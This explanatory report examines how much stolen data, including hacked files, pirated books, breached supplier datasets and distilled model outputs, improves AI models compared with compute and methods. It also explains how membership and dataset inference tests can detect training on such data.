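# Stolen data as a source of AI capability, and how its use in training might be detected

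## What counts as stolen training data, and how models learn from data

Training data is the text, code and worked examples from which a developer builds an AI model. Much of it comes from the public web. Developers also license it, buy it, commission it from experts and generate it with other models. Some has come, or has allegedly come, from pirate libraries, breached company networks and competitors' chatbots without the owners' consent. How much does such data help a developer who already has computing power, good methods and trillions of words of other text? And can an outsider tell from the finished model that it was trained on this data?

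How much a document improves a model is only loosely linked to how easily its use in training can be detected. A document that barely changes a model is worth little to whoever took it, and usually leaves little for its owner to find. But a model can memorise a meaningless string of characters without becoming more capable, and owners can use this to detect training on their data.

### Four kinds of stolen data

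"Stolen" here covers any data that someone took or copied without the holder's permission. This definition is broader than theft in criminal law and includes four rather different things.

The plainest kind of stolen data is a file taken by hackers. In 2017 it emerged that intruders had exfiltrated records from the credit-reporting agency Equifax, meaning they had copied them out of its network without permission. In February 2020 the US attorney general, William Barr, accused four Chinese military hackers of taking the names, birth dates and social security numbers of nearly 150 million Americans (*Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*). He said such thefts "can feed China's development of artificial intelligence tools", but named no model trained on the data. A language model can learn little from lists of names and numbers anyway. *Taking a Bigger Byte*,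 testimony to a US congressional commission by Joseph Lin (2026), the head of a company called Twenty Technologies, lists more useful things that stolen data could supply: source code, labelled data, specialist texts, operational records, and the evaluation sets developers use to measure their models.

The best-documented case involving pirated copies of published works is that of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), a co-founder downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books, in early 2021. The company later downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from another, the Pirate Library Mirror.

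A developer's own training material can also be stolen. This includes datasets, expert labels (a physician's or lawyer's written answers, or their grades for a model's answers) and task environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a job and a program checks the result. Outside suppliers make much of this material. One of them, Mercor, recruits experts to produce data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a breach in spring 2026 after hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software library. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that an extortion gang claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. Whether customers' datasets were taken remained unconfirmed, but The Next Web reported in *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training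 secrets at risk* (2026) that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating.

The last kind is answers from someone else's model, collected in breach of its terms of service. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and developers often do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

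Stealing training data is different from stealing a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Someone who copies the weights can run the finished model the same day, while someone who copies the data still has to train a model on it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built a model with 32 billion weights, which took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. That model is small compared with those of the leading companies. Having a model's weights also doesn't provide its training data, and many developers publish the weights but keep the data private.

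Scraping, the automatic copying of public web pages, also falls outside the definition, because its lawfulness is in dispute. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules for web-scraped data as still underdeveloped. The line between scraped and stolen data is not always clear, because a crawler can copy a pirated novel from an open page without anyone at the company having chosen it.

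### How a model learns, and where stolen data would enter

A language model does one thing: given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a unit of about four characters of English. Loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens:

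loss = −(1/*n*) × [ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ]

Training repeatedly runs text through the model and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The loss falls on text in general because the model learns grammar, facts and ways of arguing, but it falls slightly further on texts in the training set than on similar texts outside it. Many detection methods test for this difference.

Engineers prepare the text before training. According to the District Court, Anthropic copied the chosen books from its library, removed headers, page numbers and similar text, deleted duplicates where wanted, and turned the remaining text into tokens.

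Ettinger and colleagues published all the data and intermediate model versions from the Olmo 3 project, so it is a convenient guide to the stages of training. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 140,000 tokens, or about one part in 42 million of that data. The next stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and the one after that used up to 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents.

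Post-training turns the resulting text-predictor into a model that does tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The datasets are far smaller than those used in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that copied most of the Olmo recipe, used 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Developers vary the stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines Apertus 1.5, a recent open model in which reinforcement learning came before preference tuning, and a version of Olmo 3 that skipped supervised fine-tuning.

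Post-training took about nine of the 56 days of the Olmo run. The leading companies publish no comparable accounts, and their reinforcement learning may well take a much larger share.

Pirated books and hacked documents would mostly enter at pretraining, where they would be added to an enormous amount of other data. Expert labels would enter at the supervised and preference stages, where a few thousand good examples are a noticeable fraction of the data. Task environments would be used in reinforcement learning. The most obvious use of a rival model's answers is as supervised examples, but *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, also lists reinforcement learning among the uses.

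The training stage at which stolen data is used also affects how easily it can be detected. Training on a stolen book directly lowers the model's loss on the book's text. In a stolen task environment, the model trains largely on its own attempts, while the stolen material is the task and the checker. Testing for unusually low loss on the stolen files would therefore probably be less effective for a stolen environment than for a stolen book.

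### The arithmetic of a test

Suppose an owner has ten texts of the same kind and length, and suppose, for the sake of the example, that we know which five of them a model trained on. The model's loss on each is:

| | Loss |
|---|---|
| Five texts in the training data (members) | 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3 |
| Five texts not in it (non-members) | 2.3, 2.7, 3.0, 3.4, 3.6 |

A test starts from a null hypothesis, the explanation that the tester is trying to rule out, which here is that the model never trained on the disputed text. If we treat the status of the text with loss 2.1 as unknown and compare it with the five known non-members, its loss is the lowest of the six. If the null hypothesis were true and the six texts were otherwise alike, each would be equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the chance of this result would be one in six, or about 0.17. This is the p-value, the probability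 of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.17 is weak evidence against the null hypothesis, but with 99 comparison texts instead of five, the lowest loss would give a p-value of 0.01.

The comparison depends heavily on the texts being otherwise alike. If the comparison texts are newer or on harder subjects, their loss will be higher for reasons unrelated to training.

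Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the same ranking in a different setting. They use a secret key to hide a statistical pattern in the owner's texts, then rank that key's score among the scores of many unused keys. They chose ranking over the standard formula because the formula assumes that the measurements are independent, and their trial runs suggested that this assumption could fail.

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model was not trained on the data. It is not the probability that the developer is innocent. If a tester checked 1,000 models that were not trained on the data and accused every model with a p-value of 0.01 or less, the tester would wrongly accuse about ten of them.

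This rate of wrongful accusation is the false positive rate. If we classify each of the ten texts as a member when its loss is below 2.5, we correctly identify three of the five members, a true positive rate of 60%, and wrongly flag one of the five non-members, a false positive rate of 20%. With a stricter threshold of 2.2, we identify two members and flag no non-members. But with only five non-members, zero errors is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true error rate as high as 45%. Supporting a claim of a 1% false positive rate requires running the test on several hundred texts known to be non-members, or several hundred models known not to have been trained on the data in question.

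AUC does not depend on where the line is drawn. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores as more member-like (here, has a lower loss) than a randomly chosen non-member. The table has 25 such pairs, and the member has the lower loss in 19 of them, so the AUC is 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.0.

An AUC of 0.76 shows that there is a real signal, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation because it averages over all possible thresholds, including those that produce many false positives. The figure to look for in any claim of detection is the true positive rate at a small false positive rate. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, notes that researchers have moved to this measure from plain accuracy for this sort of test.

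Membership inference tests whether a single text was in a model's training data. Dataset inference does the same for a whole collection of texts, and can combine many signals that are each too weak to be informative alone.

### What an outsider can get at

Which tests are possible depends on how much of the suspect model the tester can reach.

A tester who can see only a model's answers, as an ordinary user does, can ask it to continue a passage and check whether the original text comes back, or look for errors peculiar to the owner's data. Finding neither is weak evidence that the data was not used. In the Anthropic case, the plaintiffs contended, and the District Court assumed, that the underlying models could recite their books almost word for word. Yet the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy, because other software filtered the model's inputs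 and outputs.

Some services also return the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. If a service does this for text the tester supplies, the tester can compute the loss, which makes most of the statistical tests possible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues assume this level of access but acknowledge that it is expensive on a commercial service, where the tester might have to make a separate call for every token. They needed it for the cases they cared about, in which the model had trained on only a little marked text and the signal in its ordinary written output was too faint.

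With the full weights, the tester can run the model on any text, as often as needed, without a filter and without the developer knowing. Developers that publish their weights are therefore the easiest to scrutinize in this way, and they include several of the Chinese companies accused of distillation. The leading American models are mostly closed, so an outsider who suspects one of them has much less access for testing.

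### Trained on, and stolen

All of these tests assess whether the model trained on the data. They don't assess whether somebody stole the data, and either can be true without the other.

Anthropic's library held three pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night*. The company also bought the book in print, had the binding removed and scanned the pages. The pirated and scanned copies contain the same words, so once engineers have cleaned and tokenised the text, a model's low loss on the novel cannot show which copy was used for training. The company also kept pirated books after deciding not to train on them, and a test of the model would not detect that piracy.

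The U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) summarises the ruling in that case: the judge analysed Anthropic's training separately from its building of a pirated library, and held that only the training was fair use. After the ruling, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

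Data can also reach a second developer through a sale. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian news report by Куликова, describes how the founders of two competing suppliers criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's head denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Testing a client's model would not reveal whether the client had bought a dataset or obtained it by hacking.

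## How much data contributes beside compute and algorithms

The claim that data drives AI progress can mean that a model without data learns nothing, which is true but uninformative. It can mean that much of the past improvement in models came from better datasets. Or it can mean that one more batch of data would noticeably improve a model already trained on trillions of tokens. A thief's gain depends on whether the last claim is true, and that claim can be false even if the other two are true.

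### The scaling law

In 2022 a team at DeepMind led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to their losses. People usually call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team then built:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*L* is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data. The team estimated the constants *A*, *B*, *E*, *a* and *b* from its training runs.

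It published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, these give a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.084, so the predicted loss is about 1.857. Adding another trillion tokens of similar text lowers the loss by 0.0015. A training run takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a developer with ten times the compute could instead raise both parameters and tokens by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. That would lower the loss by 0.050, more than thirty times as much.

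The published constants were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a chart and got a different fit. The DeepMind paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes a real difference when the number raised to that power is in the billions or trillions. Its fitting software had also stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For the same model they give:

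| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for limited model size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Fall in loss from one trillion more tokens | 0.0015 | 0.0007 |
| Fall in loss from ten times the compute | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The correction halves the value of the extra trillion tokens, to a fall in loss of 0.0007. This raises the probability the model gives to the right next token by about 0.07% on (geometric) average. Even an unlimited supply of ordinary text could only remove the data penalty of 0.032, which is less than the gain from ten times the compute. Yet if the developer lost 99% of the original 15 trillion tokens, the loss would rise by 0.14, about 190 times the reduction from adding a sixteenth trillion.

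Comparing 7% more data with ten times the compute is a little uneven, but data also contributes less when the added compute is equal. Training on the extra trillion tokens takes about 7% more compute, and spending that on a larger model instead would lower the loss by 0.0018, more than twice as much as the extra tokens would. This is because the model already has 214 tokens per parameter, while the corrected law puts the best ratio for a fixed compute budget at around 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the original advice on this ratio robust. Developers exceed it on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

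All of these figures are rough. The DeepMind team fitted the law to models trained on at most 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the number in the example, and the standard error of *B* in the corrected fit is more than half of *B*. But the gain from the extra trillion tokens would have to be about fifty times larger than estimated to match the gain from ten times the compute.

### When the extra data is not average

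The formula treats every token as a draw from the same mixture, but a thief would have little reason to steal more of the same mixture. Suppose a developer has only a billion tokens on a specialised subject and steals another billion. If the law held within that subject, doubling the data would cut the subject's data penalty by 22%, whereas the extra trillion tokens of general text cut the data penalty for general text by about 2%.

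This probably overstates the stolen data's contribution, because a model also learns about a narrow subject from the rest of its training data. The gain is also limited to that subject. If such texts make up one in 10,000 tokens of the text used to evaluate the model, lowering the loss on them by 0.1 would lower the average loss by only 0.00001. That would make little difference to someone who wanted a better general model, though the stolen data might still be very useful for building a model specialized in that subject.

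The law's constants depend on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues mention an earlier finding that higher-quality text shifts the best balance towards larger models and fewer tokens. So the law describes what happened when one team trained on its own mixture of text, and it doesn't give a value per token that applies to all data.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect post-training. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses since its first Claude model in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to a Chinese news account of the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.279. (Anthropic measures loss on a different scale from the one above, so the numbers aren't comparable.) But their scores on the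 company's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored much lower on the same index, 137 against 149.

The scaling law therefore cannot price the expert labels and task environments that suppliers such as Mercor produce, which developers use mainly after pretraining.

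### Repeated data and the supply of text

A developer short of text can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how quickly this stops helping. If *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh data is

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

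where R* is a constant of about 15.4. The first repeats are nearly as good as new text. A second pass over a trillion tokens is worth about 0.97 trillion fresh ones, and four passes in all are worth 3.7 trillion. Then the returns shrink: sixteen passes are worth 10.6 trillion, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 trillion.

Being able to reuse data weakens the motive for stealing ordinary text. Training twice on the dataset a developer already has gives almost the same benefit as doubling it through theft, and uses the same amount of compute. Theft is more likely to be worthwhile when the developer has already repeated its text many times, or has hardly any text of the kind it needs.

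Some worry that AI is running out of data because the supply of public text is limited. Many of the best-known open datasets are selected from the same source, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and better selection cannot keep producing gains forever. Developers can generate synthetic text with other models, but public experiments have not settled how far this can replace new human writing.

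No shortage of text had halted progress in pretraining by late 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's loss also fell, from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. These figures don't show whether the gains came from new text, better selection, synthetic data or better methods, but they make it hard to argue that leading companies had to steal text to keep improving their models.

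### New data against new methods

Researchers compare a better dataset with a better training method by converting both into compute multipliers. If training a model to a given score takes 10 units of computation on an old dataset and 2 on a new one, the new dataset has a compute multiplier of 5. The same calculation works for a new network design or training procedure.

An experiment from September 2026 used this measure to separate the effect of data from that of methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters picked a representative open model recipe and a public dataset, then trained models on combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and included changes to how models represent the position of words and keep their internal numbers stable, and to how training adjusts the weights. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, had only about 9 billion tokens, from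 web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The latest, UltraFineWeb, came from a far larger crawl of the web, filtered partly with a classifier trained to pick out pages likely to improve a model.

The experimenters used five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They could not rank the models by loss, because a model's training data affects which texts it predicts well. Instead, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and worked out how much computation each combination needed to match the 2019 baseline.

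At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from 2019 to 2025 data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from 2019 to 2025 recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Under the corrected scaling law, a compute multiplier of 10 would help the 70-billion-parameter model about fifty times as much as its sixteenth trillion tokens, if a multiplier that large still holds at that scale. The gain comes from choosing better text, which the law doesn't capture because it assumes average tokens.

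The combined gain was smaller than the product of the two multipliers. The experimenters found that adding the separate effects of recipe and dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, and concluded that the gains were mostly independent. But when they changed both at once, scores improved 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44. It is therefore safer to say that data gave the larger gain than to assign it an exact share of the total.

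They also gave reasons why the result may not hold for large models:

- A small model has little room to store what it learns, so junk in its training data costs it a lot. A large model can absorb almost anything useful, even when much of the surrounding text is poor.
- Strict filtering leaves less text. A large model would have to repeat it dozens of times, and might do better with a bigger dataset of lower average quality. This matters more because developers train leading models on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla balance suggests.
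- Many improvements in methods exist to make enormous training runs possible at all, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment with small runs gives them almost no credit.

Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 10²⁴ operations by the 6 × N × D rule, 100,000 times the largest budget in these experiments. The experimenters tuned mainly the learning rate, so some recipes may have performed below their best.

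Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that combines 22 sources, scored much worse on benchmarks than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile contains medical and scientific papers, program code, legal opinions and patents, while the benchmarks mostly consist of general questions in ordinary English. Specialist text stolen from a company could likewise do little for a model's general scores, or even lower them if it displaces more relevant text, though it might still help a great deal with tasks involving patents.

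The 12-fold gain came from collecting and filtering public web pages, and the datasets were free to download. A competitor that wanted this gain would need a good filter more than stolen documents. The experiment did not test new human-written sources, expert labels or synthetic text, so it does not show how much a leading model might gain from private material, including the pirated books discussed in the next section.

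### Why "algorithmic progress" often includes data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into more compute and better algorithms. They can estimate the compute used in a training run fairly well, but they can't observe algorithmic progress directly. So they measure how much models improved, subtract what the extra compute would explain, and call the rest algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting capital and labour. If models became 100 times better on an index that should rise in proportion to compute, and compute rose tenfold, the estimate of algorithmic progress is also tenfold. A cleaner dataset raises this estimate just as a better network design does.

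In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used a version of this method on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Growth in compute still contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

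The formula used by Ho and colleagues starts from the Chinchilla law but replaces the number of tokens with "effective data", which grows with the calendar year. If the fitted growth rate were a doubling each year, a trillion tokens in 2023 would count as much as two trillion in 2022. That growth could come from a procedure that learns more from each token or from a filter that removes spam before training, and the formula does not separate the two. Ho and colleagues list both textbook-quality examples and the pruning of poor data among the improvements that let models learn from smaller datasets.

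A later estimate has the same ambiguity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. The method assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The paper estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about sixfold a year, against 2.8-fold in the 2024 estimate. Benchmark scores include gains from post-training, so the effect of specially written questions and answers can also be counted as algorithmic progress.

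In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind such figures. The eight-month halving implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they added and removed individual improvements in small models, they could account for less than tenfold. They reached about 76-fold by including other researchers' estimates for better datasets, tokenizers and mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token.

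Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by arguing that some improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts saves about 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues found a real case in the transformer, the network design behind current language models. It was about 77 times as efficient as the design it replaced at the compute budgets of 2017, and by extrapolation 352 times as efficient at those of 2023. Counting such effects raised the total efficiency gain they could account for to 3,360-fold. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and better data selection is one of several possible explanations.

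The comparison between 12.0 and 3.7 depends on the starting date. The 2026 experiment started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest algorithmic gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. Starting from 2012 would have favoured methods far more. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the same improvement can appear to grow by 63% a year when measured against an old design, but not grow at all when measured against a newer one.

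Gundlach and colleagues relied on an existing study rather than running their own dataset experiments. That study, which covered training runs of between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations, reported a tenfold gain from its own filtered dataset, DCLM, but found most older web datasets within a factor of three of each other. The tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold one and comes from larger runs, so it is some evidence that the benefit of good filtering extends beyond very small models. These runs were still far smaller than those used to train leading models.

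Some people in the field go further and argue that most recent "algorithmic" progress is really data progress. They point to Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which performs much better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having nearly the same architecture. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. Leading companies have also been paying large sums for expert labels and task environments, which suggests that such data improves their models. The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 is only suggestive, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, and nobody has published a full-scale test that uses the same modern recipe and compute budget to train a model on each dataset.

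Reinforcement learning is hard to credit to either data or algorithms alone. Learning to train models by trial and error was an advance in methods, but it works only with suitable tasks, ways to check the results, and a pretrained model good enough to succeed at some of the tasks. How much credit goes to data therefore depends partly on definitions. *My picture of the present in AI*, for instance, guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress, but counts spending on data separately.

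Kaplan argues in his post that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. This is strong evidence that the size of the final training run no longer determines which model is best, but weaker evidence about the value of data, because better datasets may account for part of what he calls algorithmic progress.

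He also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. As 机器之心 explains, developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. Filtering data also takes compute, since the surest way to tell whether one dataset is better than another is to train models on both and compare them. A company with plenty of compute can keep finding and making better data, while a thief gets a single dataset that was chosen to suit someone else's model at the time of the theft.

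## Whether hacked files and pirated books improve a leading model

Since at least 2020, American officials and security specialists have argued that China's hacking campaigns supply its AI developers with training data. For such data to explain much of a leading model's capability, four things have to be true:

1. The hackers hold a large amount of data that a model can learn from.
2. Developers can't get equivalent data lawfully.
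3. Training on the data makes a model measurably more capable.
4. The gain is large compared with what the developer could get from more compute.

If only the first three hold, theft is useful to a developer but doesn't decide who builds the best models.

### The case that theft feeds AI

Jeff Greene and Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute argued in a 2023 opinion article in The Hill, *China’s decades-long cyber theft could finally pay off*, that China had stolen far more than it could use, because exploiting stolen secrets took people with the right languages and expertise. They expected AI to remove that limit, and said China could use the stockpile to train models that find patterns and suggest new products. They gave no example of this happening, and wrote that "we must assume" China can do it.

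Lin gave a fuller version on April 30, 2026, at a hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He described three ways data can contribute to AI. Stolen or purchased data can provide training material that would otherwise be slow or expensive to get. Chinese companies also collect new data by putting cheap AI into factories, warehouses and robots. The same data can also go into military systems, such as drones and software that helps commanders make decisions. Lin has a commercial interest in how seriously Congress takes the threat, because his company builds offensive cyber tools and his first recommendation was sustained offensive pressure on Chinese hackers.

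Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre, told the same hearing how the factory route might work. When a robot drops a part or an inspection system misses a defect, the outcome is a labelled example that can train the next model. Most of her account is about what could happen, and the data in it comes from a company's own deployments and customers. She attributed Chinese developers' progress in narrowing the gap with American ones to more efficient engineering and the distillation of American models, and did not mention hacked files.

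Government statements are less specific than people sometimes suggest. According to Lin, the US intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment concluded that China was pursuing AI leadership through "licit and illicit" means, including cyber operations and the acquisition of intellectual property. That covers stolen chip designs and training methods as well as training data. Lin also cites the Justice Department's data security programme, which restricts transfers of sensitive American data to countries such as China. The programme is based on the premise that adversaries will almost certainly use commercially obtained data to support AI development, among other things. This premise is a forecast, and it concerns purchased rather than stolen data.

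All of these sources infer that stolen data goes into training, but none reports an observed case of a developer training a model on hacked files. Intelligence agencies may know of cases they keep secret, and a developer would have strong reason to hide one, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence against the argument.

Its logic also has two gaps. One is that using AI to read stolen data is different from training AI on it. A thief with ten million stolen documents and too few translators can have an existing model search, translate and summarise them. This would solve the problem that Greene and Lawson describe without any training. The model would be no more capable afterwards, and its weights would contain no trace of the documents.

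The other gap is between the people who hold the data and the people who build the models. Lin describes US criminal cases from 2025 in which Chinese contractors hacked foreign networks and sold the stolen data to several state customers. Those customers would then have to pass the files to an AI developer. If a commercial developer trained on them, its model might repeat pieces of them to any user, and several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to examine. Staheli's partial answer is that Chinese authorities can compel companies and research institutes to pool their data. This makes a secret military model trained on stolen files fairly plausible, but the argument is less convincing for the public models that compete with Claude and GPT.

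### How much text a thief could hold

News reports give the size of a breach in terabytes, and one terabyte of plain English is very roughly 200 billion tokens. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gives the training set of the small Qwen3 8B model as 36 trillion tokens, which would be about 180 terabytes of plain text.

The table converts several collections at the same rate of 140,000 tokens per book. The Common Pile is a public dataset of text that anyone may legally reuse. The Mercor figure is based on the generous assumption that every byte of the code and database hackers claimed to have taken was readable text.

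| Collection | Approximate tokens | Share of 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Books3, 196,640 pirated books | 28 billion | 0.08% |
| Source code and user database in the Mercor claim | 230 billion | 0.6% |
| Seven million pirated books | 1 trillion | 2.7% |
| The Common Pile, before filtering | 1.5 trillion | 4.2% |

Anthropic downloaded about seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, so a developer can get far more text from piracy than from even a large corporate breach. File sizes can also overstate how much text a pirated collection contains. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, notes that Meta's engineers downloaded hundreds of terabytes from pirate libraries. A novel takes up less than a megabyte as plain text but can take up tens of megabytes as a scan, so most of those terabytes were probably page images and formatting.

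Hacked data usually contains even less usable text per terabyte. For example, Chinese hackers sought telephone call records when they broke into American telecommunications companies. Each row gives two phone numbers, a time, a duration and perhaps a location. A language model would learn the format after a few thousand rows. After that, the remaining task would be to predict which number a stranger will dial next, which is mostly impossible, so another billion rows would teach it almost nothing. An intelligence service would still value the records highly, because ordinary software can use them to trace who talks to whom.

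Personnel files are more like prose. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. If each file held 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 108 billion tokens, or 0.3% of Qwen3's training set. Much of that text would be the same form repeated millions of times, and developers remove duplicates before training.

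A government that has been hacking for twenty years may well hold more text than any of these examples. But to double a modern training set, it would need roughly 180 terabytes of clean, varied, non-repeating text, which it would have to separate from databases, videos, installation files and backups.

### What a developer could get lawfully instead

A company's private source code is clearly useful for training, since code is among the most valuable things a language model trains on. How much it would improve a model depends on what it adds to the code already publicly available. Kandpal and colleagues trained models using only openly licensed code and text, and these were particularly good at programming, beating comparable models by a wide margin. So a developer can get a lot of good code for free.

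Private company records include messages, tickets and meetings that show how a team found a problem and decided what to do about it, which public code mostly lacks. Developers can now buy such records lawfully. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reported that Mercor was looking for start-ups that had failed or been acquired, and offering up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for their code, Slack messages, emails, shared documents and recordings of online meetings. That is little compared with the cost of training a leading model, which suggests that a developer who wants the working records of an ordinary software company doesn't need to steal them.

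The code of a leading chip designer or AI laboratory generally isn't for sale. But a competitor who stole it would gain more by having engineers read it and copy the design than by adding a few million lines of it to a training set of trillions of tokens.

A person's genome can be written as about three billion letters of text. But any two people's genomes are about 99.9% identical, so each additional genome adds little new information, and no number of them would teach a chatbot to reason. A specialised biology model could learn much more from genomes linked to medical histories, because public sequence databases mostly lack the links between genetic variants and diseases. Chinese developers have difficulty getting lawful access to these linked records. The US National Institutes of Health closed its controlled-access databases to Chinese institutions in April 2025. However, Lin reports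 that the Chinese government is investing heavily in collecting health and genetic data, so it has a large domestic supply.

AI companies can buy books instead of pirating them. According to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of a case that thirteen authors brought against Meta, the company first tried to license books from publishers but gave up because this was harder than it had expected. Anthropic bought and scanned printed books after downloading pirated ones. At an assumed $10 each, seven million second-hand books would cost $70 million before scanning, which a leading company could afford. Piracy saved these companies time and trouble, and perhaps got them some books that are hard to find, but most of the text was available by other means.

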